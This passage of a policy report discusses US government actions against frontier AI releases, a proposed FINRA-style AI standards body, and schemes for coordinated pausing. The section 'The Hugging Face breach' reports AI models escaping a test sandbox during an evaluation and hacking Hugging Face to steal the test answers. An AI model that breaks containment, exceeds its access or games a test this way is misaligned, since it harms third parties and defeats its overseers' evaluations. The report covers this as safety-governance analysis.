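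Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. But it had agreed to such evaluations in May, before the government acted against Anthropic, so its cooperation isn't good evidence that the threat worked.

### The Defense Production Act

The government might also be able to compel developers through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) used the Act to make developers share their safety test results. Republicans and much of the industry considered that an overreach, and Trump repealed the order. According to Axios, he had not invoked the Act against AI developers by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

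The Act mainly lets the government demand information and put its own orders ahead of other customers', so it isn't an obvious way to keep a product off the market. It would be more useful for finding out what a developer knows. Under the voluntary review, a developer can decline to show the government its model.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day it briefed a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It didn't plan to publish the framework or share it with companies outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

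The public therefore knows the outline in the June order and a few details from the press. For example, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts lower-cost open models. The exemption makes sense if those models are much less capable. But a capable open model needs review before release more than a hosted one does, because nobody can recall its weights.

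The government has good reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A detailed description of the cyber tests could help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the government should hide how long a review takes, what happens if it finds a problem, or who qualifies as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

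Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the briefing, because they can plan a launch around the rules. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The White House still hadn't released the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

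It isn't publicly clear whether any developer has used the framework since August. The release of GPT-5.6 and Google's early access both came before the framework was finished. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, so it is even harder for outsiders to tell whether a later test was part of it. They may not learn this from the results either, because the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026).

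| | Who starts a review | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who can lift or overturn the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, after Amazon's report | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | The Commerce Department, or a court |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, by showing officials the model | Federal officials, then OpenAI | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI, in practice once officials are satisfied |
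| Voluntary framework | The developer | The NSA decides which models are covered; it is unclear who judges their safety | The developer | The developer |

The framework gives only formal answers. In practice, a developer that ignores officials' concerns might receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department would then have the final say unless a court intervened.

### The case for acting quickly

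If the officials were right about Fable, acting quickly mattered a great deal, because the model was already available to the public and a working jailbreak can spread online in hours. Congress could not have passed a law in time, but the Commerce Department could act the same day. It could also relax the restrictions in stages, starting with organisations that would use Mythos to defend their own systems.

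Acting first also made mistakes easier to correct. If the danger was exaggerated, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days of access, whereas nobody could have undone a real attack. But Anthropic expects every frontier model to have some jailbreak, so the same reasoning could justify suspending any of them unless officials must also have good evidence that the danger is serious.

Some people who disliked how the government improvised still thought it was right to step in. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that setting rules for powerful models was right for both companies and government "given where things are", but that the country should never have reached this point. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, strongly criticised the administration but accepted that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Altman called OpenAI's experience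 "a very productive process", but he had reason to be polite because OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

### Complaints about ad hoc decisions

Developers and investors mainly wanted to know the rules in advance. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the interventions "hugely bearish" because investors would value developers less if the government could delay their best products.

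Delays matter more when a developer's lead is small. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival loses a fifth of its lead if it is offline for 18 days, and a third if it waits for a 30-day review. A review that applied equally to every American developer wouldn't change their order much, but it would help Chinese developers, which don't have to wait. Sacks warned that Trump was departing from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios also cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, keeping Fable from foreigners protected the United States less than officials hoped.

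Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, raised a similar concern, telling Axios that the decisions felt "very ad hoc" and that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. Stopping one company's model because another company reported it does little for safety if nobody checks the other models. How the government treats a developer may also depend on whether someone with access to a cabinet secretary complains about it.

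Critics also suspected political motives. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were still fighting over it in court. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts somewhat against this suspicion because OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. They used a milder method on OpenAI, but that may have been because GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public. Because the government kept its reasons secret and held no hearing, outsiders had little way to tell whether it was acting honestly or vindictively.

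### From improvised powers to a permanent regime

The interventions showed that the government can get a hosted model taken offline within hours and restored to selected users first. But both companies cooperated, and Anthropic had already said publicly that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. A developer that sued immediately and kept its model online would have been a much harder test of the government's authority.

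The episodes provide less evidence about how well officials can judge models, because they dealt with cyberattacks, where a tester can demonstrate a jailbreak on a real piece of software. Biological risks would be harder to judge, since officials can't safely check whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous pathogen. CAISI may also be too small for the work. Its budget was $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI action plan.

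The current administration improvised this arrangement, and a future one could abandon it just as easily. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore called for legislation that would also bind later presidents. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Such a statute would also have to limit export-control letters and informal requests, or officials could keep using them to avoid the courts.

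Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, questioned whether the main check should happen at release. Companies want to launch quickly, so she expects anything that must happen beforehand to be rushed. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. Fable's history partly supports her view. The government took part in weeks of testing before the launch, but three days after it the Commerce Department decided the model was too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

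## An industry-funded standards body under government supervision

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called Washington's improvised action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. On 14 July he published a plan for a permanent body that would test frontier models before release, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

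### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry while a government agency supervises it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and has used such bodies to govern financial markets since 1934. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how the arrangement works.

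Every brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA drafts the rules and the SEC can reject them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, a process that often takes a few months.

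FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A bar is a serious threat because brokers have no other body to join, whereas a public company that dislikes one stock exchange can list its shares on another.

### Hassabis's proposal

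In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the new body to decide which models count as frontier by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and updating them regularly. A model that met the thresholds would be covered regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. All other models would be exempt.

A benchmark threshold would cover a small model that reasons very well even if it took little compute to train, which a training-compute threshold could miss. But nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone runs the benchmarks, and a developer that wanted to avoid review might put off running them. Hassabis expects developers to want the designation because it would be prestigious.

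At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could share a model a week before launch and still be taking part.

The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters. It could check AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It could also check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans.

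Developers would help design the first tests, which the body would revise perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

In his essay, Hassabis asks for independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He went further in the interview, describing a board with a majority of independent members. It would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside industry and government members.

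Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would then have much the same power to block releases as the agency Amodei wants, although industry would fund the body. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, what a model would have to do to pass, or where a developer could appeal.

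### The power to slow everyone down

The essay also suggests that the framework could get stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This power differs from safety testing, which assesses one model regardless of what other developers are doing. In a slowdown, each developer holds back because the others do, even if its own model has passed every test. Five models might each pass while the industry as a whole moved too fast for anyone to prepare for the next ones.

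A body with both powers would regulate developers and coordinate them, and it could use the first power to help enforce the second. In the two-developer example, releasing is worth 1 more than holding, so a developer would hold if the penalty for ignoring a slowdown were greater than 1. Losing the US market would probably be a much larger penalty than that for an American developer, but it might be a very small one for a Chinese developer with few American customers.

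Refusing a pass only constrains a developer that wants to release a model. During a slowdown, a developer could keep training in secret and submit its improved model afterwards, so the body would also need a way to monitor work inside each company. A company still training its first frontier model would not have to slow down and could catch up, because Hassabis defines a frontier lab as one that already has a frontier model.

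Stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organisations, do something similar when they halt all trading in a crash. The first halt comes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and it normally lasts 15 minutes. Traders know in advance what starts and ends a halt. There is no equivalent threshold for AI, and Hassabis doesn't say who would judge that a slowdown was necessary or when it should end.

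### Two other ways to design it

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposed copying FINRA in April, before Hassabis did, and Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO", according to Lawfare.

Thomas would have Congress create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum from the start. The Forum is an existing industry group that includes every major developer except xAI. It would write binding rules, which might set a minimum period of testing or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety.

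He gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The supervising agency could also have the power to sue if the Forum did nothing.

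The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to private organisations. Thomas also argues that a statute would let rival companies agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

Thomas's proposed board is less independent than the one Hassabis described. Each member company would have a seat alongside independent directors. With a dozen member companies, the independents would need at least 13 seats for a majority, making a board of at least 25. Thomas wants balance between the two groups but doesn't require an independent majority.

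Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, are less interested in the legal form than in money and access. They would divide the work into three parts:

- Writing the standards, which only money from outside the industry would pay for.
- Building shared testing tools, which developers could fund and help staff.
- Evaluating the models, which they would give to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND.

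They would also tie developers' funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models the company uses only internally. Evaluators now usually see what a developer chooses to show them, one release at a time.

Thomas disagrees with Nguyen and colleagues about who should write the standards. Thomas wants developers involved because they know the most about the models. Nguyen and colleagues want no AI company's money to influence the definition of "safe", but they accept that expertise is concentrated in those companies. Their plan therefore depends on training evaluators who can make a career outside those companies, which would take years.

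They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every developer's best models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings would have to be secret, and they want classification rules in place before the first such finding.

| | Who starts a review | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who can lift or overturn the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
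| Hassabis, voluntary stage | The developer | The standards body | The developer | The developer |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | The developer, which must submit the model | The standards body | The standards body, within the United States | Not specified |
| Thomas | The developer, under the Forum's rules | The Forum | The Forum, or a court if the agency sues | The supervising agency, then presumably the courts |

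### What the White House did with the idea

The proposal was popular at first. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes regulation, said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also listed Republican senator Dave McCormick as a supporter.

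Within days of the essay, news emerged that the administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the proposed regulator would answer to the SEC and that AI companies and Wall Street firms would set safety standards together. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear how the regulator would be funded or what it would test.

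Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) reported the same on 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach*. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, which leaves most of the checking to the companies.

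No such body was publicly known to exist by early December. Hassabis had told Axios he wanted one operating before the end of the year.

An executive order could probably have created only the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal. The second stage amounts to a compulsory licence, even if a private organisation does the testing, so Congress would almost certainly need to pass a law to create it.

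### Expertise and speed

Supporters of self-regulation think that government agencies can't keep up with a complicated industry by themselves. Selig (2026), who chairs the federal commission that regulates futures trading, said in *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference* that financial markets are too complex and fast-moving for agencies alone, though he was speaking at FINRA's own event. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) made a similar argument about AI, a year after the same outlet published a case for abolishing FINRA.

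The argument for an industry-funded body is probably stronger for AI than for finance. Such a body could pay salaries closer to what AI developers pay and buy the computing power that large tests need. It could also replace an outdated test immediately and let the government object later, as FINRA does with minor rule changes.

CAISI's recent history also supports this. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that the administration had picked Fall after dropping its first choice for having once worked at Anthropic. If experience at a developer disqualifies people from a government testing office, the office has very few experts to hire. An industry-funded body could more easily employ people with that experience, but it would then have to deal with the conflict of interest that worried the administration.

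### Dependence on the companies that pay

Nguyen and colleagues compare a developer-funded body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and many that received top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is a little too harsh. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. A developer couldn't do this if the law recognised only one standards body. But all the developers would still want easy tests, and a body with no competitors could become lenient towards everyone.

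The fewer members an industry-funded standards body has, the more it depends on each one. If FINRA's members all paid the same, each would provide about 0.03% of its budget, and none could do much damage by leaving. In a body with five members paying equal shares, each would provide 20%. The largest brokerages pay more than the smallest, so the real contrast is less extreme, but a single AI developer would still have far more influence than a single brokerage.

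Developers would have the most influence during Hassabis's voluntary stage, when any of them could withdraw its money and its models. The body would also be designing its tests and setting its first precedents during this stage. A fee fixed by law would remove the threat to leave. The long agreements that Nguyen and colleagues suggest would also remove it, but only until they came up for renewal.

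FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which would warn investors about them, but it labeled no firms in the first year. According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be quick to see misconduct. FINRA may also have had information that SLCG lacked, and one year is a short time to judge a new power. But even if SLCG was wrong about nine of the 13 firms, FINRA still missed four.

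This failure matters for AI because labelling a brokerage as dangerous is fairly similar to deciding that a model has failed a test. FINRA had the legal power and plenty of money, and it still didn't act. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, so a majority-independent board like the one Hassabis wants may not be enough.

When FINRA does punish its members, the penalties may be too small. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. An AI standards body that could withhold access to the US market would have a much stronger penalty, but might hesitate to use it on a company that supplied a fifth of its budget.

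Thomas replies that every kind of regulator risks capture, and that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the benefits of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC is judging its own system, so this isn't very strong evidence. His better argument is that a dozen developers are easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. Bernie Madoff could hide an enormous fraud among them, whereas rivals, researchers and journalists watch each frontier release closely. But they can only criticise a lenient decision if the body publishes its findings.

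### Dependence on the president

The White House could still influence a standards body that is independent of developers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency, including the SEC but not the Federal Reserve, answers to the president. According to Gadinis, the administration's plan by September was for the new body to report to a Treasury official, whom the president can dismiss. A president who wanted to favour one developer could pressure that official instead of the standards body.

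Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers to copy how accountants set international standards. The profession created a committee for this in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, the profession separated the board that writes the standards from the industry that paid for it. Board members now work full-time, give up jobs at other firms and draw their salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto board appointments but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to follow the standards.

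This arrangement would protect the people writing AI standards from both developers and politicians. But an accounting board doesn't decide whether a company may sell a product, and its standards bind companies only because governments require them. If a developer released a model that failed an audit, somebody with public authority would still have to stop it. The accounting board also took 28 years to become independent, and Hassabis thinks AI as capable as people in every respect is probably only a few years away.

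### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Hassabis would exempt start-ups and university researchers unless they built a frontier model. The exemption would spare small companies most of the burden, but it would also create a safety problem, because the thresholds for what counts as a frontier model would rise as AI improved.

Suppose a model counts as frontier this year if it scores 80% on the chosen benchmarks, and the body raises the threshold to 95% next year. An open-weight model that scores 85% next year would be exempt, even though it is more capable than some models the body would have tested this year. The model would be no less useful to someone planning a cyberattack just because better models exist.

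Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear threats, could be available in open-source models that no government can control. As the threshold rises, those models may fall below it. The body could address this by keeping a separate, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, even if it raised the one for general capability.

For open-weight models above the threshold, the compulsory stage would be much more useful than the voluntary one. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious vulnerabilities discovered after release, but that does little about weights people have already downloaded. Even a compulsory test would mostly affect companies that want American customers, and Kahn notes that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without submitting it.

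Existing members could also write rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI than among small brokers, because frontier models already require billions of dollars in computing power and compliance would add little. That may change if frontier models become cheaper to build, because the cost of compliance would then matter more. Three days after Hassabis's essay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive American systems.

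### Would a voluntary review become compulsory?

Hassabis intends the voluntary system to become mandatory, but that may never happen. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, with independent audits.

Without a deadline for making review compulsory, developers could keep it voluntary by arguing that the tests weren't ready. That argument would often be reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate soon goes out of date when the model keeps changing. They would rather certify a developer's processes and monitor its models continuously. If tests count as "effective and robust" only once scientists agree on them, the compulsory stage could be many years away. Congress could instead set a date and require the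 standards body to use the best tests available by then.

A voluntary review can also become hard to refuse without any change in the law. Banks and other regulated companies might treat a government check as a seal of inspection, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), and a developer that skipped it could lose them as customers. The threat of another letter like the one about Fable 5 adds to the pressure.

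This kind of pressure mainly affects developers that sell to cautious customers or worry about how the federal government will react. A company that gives away its weights, or sells mostly abroad, could skip the review with few consequences. A formal duty would at least apply to every frontier developer in the US market.

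## Agreements among developers to hold or pause together

Developers could also hold back together without a standards body by agreeing in advance on what would make them all stop. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how this might work. When one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model, its competitors would pause similar work too. Similar models tend to have similar abilities, so if one company's model can help design a pathogen, its rivals' models may soon be able to do the same.

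### The five steps of coordinated pausing

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't deploy it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model contains it, investigates the capability and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume work once they have reached set safety thresholds.

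During a pause, developers would hold back the new release, restrict access to similar models already in public use, and stop publishing related research. Because developers must be able to restrict access later, they could not release the weights of frontier models openly.

Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should stop doing related research as well as stop publishing it. If researchers keep finding better training methods during a pause, they could apply them all at once afterwards, and capabilities might jump.

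The scheme doesn't define what counts as failing or how alike two models must be to count as similar. A rival could carry on after a small change to its design if "similar" is defined narrowly, while a broad definition could let a single failure stop the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming work than for pausing it, which would make it harder for a developer to restart after a superficial fix.

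### One failed evaluation in four versions

Suppose developer A's new model fails a test of whether it would help someone with biological weapons. Developer B already offers a similar model to the public, and developer C is halfway through training one. B's and C's obligations depend on which of four versions of the scheme is in place.

Under voluntary pausing, developers A, B and C don't have to do anything. A would be expected to publish its result, and public pressure might then persuade B to restrict its model and C to stop training. Each would decide for itself when to resume, and B and C would probably do so before A. But A might never publish the result, because it would expect bad publicity.

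Under a pausing agreement, developers A, B and C have all signed a contract. An outside evaluator tests A's model, A notifies the others, B restricts access to its model and C stops training. They decide together when to resume. If C keeps training, it owes a penalty, but in many countries the others would find it hard to force C to stop. If the penalty were $200 million and C expected to gain $500 million by finishing early, C would pay and keep training. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the penalties large and tying them to revenue.

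With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside organisation. If developer A's model fails the auditor's tests, the auditor tells developers B and C, who must then pause until the auditor lets them resume. The companies don't have to discuss their plans with each other, which may reduce the antitrust risk. Alaga and Schuett found this version particularly promising because it would do a lot of good and developers might accept it. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals (now METR).

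In the legally required version, developer A must hire an auditor and report the failure to a regulator, which alerts developers B and C. The regulator can fine a developer that doesn't pause, and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require this, but expect legislation to take time and companies to lobby for weaker rules.

| | Who starts a review | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who can lift or overturn the stop |
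|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer | The developer or an evaluator it chooses | Each developer, for its own models | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer, under the contract | An outside evaluator | Each developer, which owes a penalty if it doesn't | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
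| Required pausing | The developer, by law | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

A binding pause would also give B a financial reason to share safety methods that would help A's models pass, because A's failure could take B's product off the market.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 the industry had something close to a real case. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

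Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model involved. This roughly matches the second step of coordinated pausing, but OpenAI had no agreement requiring its competitors to take the third step.

In September Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. Alaga and Schuett used the same reasoning, though Amodei's statement came more than seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

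The breach also exposed a problem with using failed tests as the trigger, because the damage happened during the test. Alaga and Schuett had warned that some evaluations could be extremely dangerous if run carelessly, because the tester deliberately tries to bring out harmful behaviour.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

The conditional pause in Anthropic's June essay is much less specific. The company only "expects" that it would join one, and only once there are systems to check that others have stopped. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process.

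Anthropic acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company was ahead. A developer commits to less by saying it expects to pause than by promising to. Even sincere conditional statements can fail. If three developers each say they will pause once the other two have, none will ever pause, because each will be waiting for the others. They need a signal to stop at the same time, such as a notice from an auditor they share.

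The essay lists three terms that a credible pause would have to settle, and it leaves all of them open.

The first question is what triggers the pause. A failed test could trigger it, but the essay is mainly concerned with AI speeding up AI research, which is hard to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower. If developers had agreed to pause once AI multiplied their output by five, the code count would have triggered a pause, but the survey wouldn't have.

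Developers would also have to agree on when the pause ends. A fixed end date is easy to check, but the danger may remain when that date arrives. Requiring developers to meet a safety condition first would better serve the purpose of the pause, though it could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to meet the condition.

Someone then has to decide whether a pause continues. If three developers decide by majority vote, two whose models are too weak for the pause to cover could keep the leader paused while they catch up. If extending a pause needs everyone's consent, any one developer can end it. An independent adjudicator would avoid both problems, but would need access to every company. Amodei has since moved in this direction, first with a plan to put outside evaluators inside companies and then, in November, with the idea of letting a federal centre decide.

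### The Pacing the Frontier statement

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause but wanted the option later.

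akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved on 28 July, lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, who had co-written the case for regulating companies instead of models, also signed, having since joined OpenAI.

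The signatories were a small minority of employees. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. But they included many of the most senior researchers. The statement was hardly a protest against management, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. It asked nothing of the companies themselves.

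Several signatories had reservations, which they published beside their names:

- Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather see a researched plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated research was the right thing to pace, and hoped the tools wouldn't be excessive.
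- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI developer, warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued.
- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "pace" means.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the statement was too soft. He called "pace" a weasel word and wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that said "stop".

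He is probably right, and that limits what we can learn from the signatures, since Moore and someone who wants an immediate halt could both sign the same request. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw the value in making it common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Common knowledge helps if they are in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the others to, but it helps much less if they disagree about when holding back is necessary.

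### From the statement to promises

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had backed him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei said he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so developers would have had no good use for the extra time. He now favours slowing down because he thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

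Amodei's plan starts with evaluators working inside each company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would make it easier to trust a joint pause, but their role as Amodei described it doesn't include the power to order one.

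He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He thinks legal obstacles mean they would need government support for some of this. The last part of his plan is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The developers would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The lawmakers didn't see the framework as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

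### What developers already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett recommended that it require members to commit to pausing. A member would notify the Forum when one of its models failed an evaluation, and the Forum would tell the other members to pause. The state lawmakers' letter suggests that developers still had no such arrangement three years later.

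The Forum has instead helped its members exchange information. In 2025 they agreed to share what they learn about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers have also cooperated to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. A rival's testers may notice problems that a company's own staff miss. But because the models were already public, the tests couldn't have delayed their release.

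The White House accord of September 2026 involved more companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. The accord's audits and internal controls might make the companies more careful, but each can comply without waiting for the others.

There is no public evidence that any of this cooperation has changed a release date. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Anthropic decided on its autumn delay by itself. So far developers have cooperated where they give up little or, in the case of distillation, where it protects their business, but a joint pause would cost them revenue.

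### False alarms and deliberate triggers

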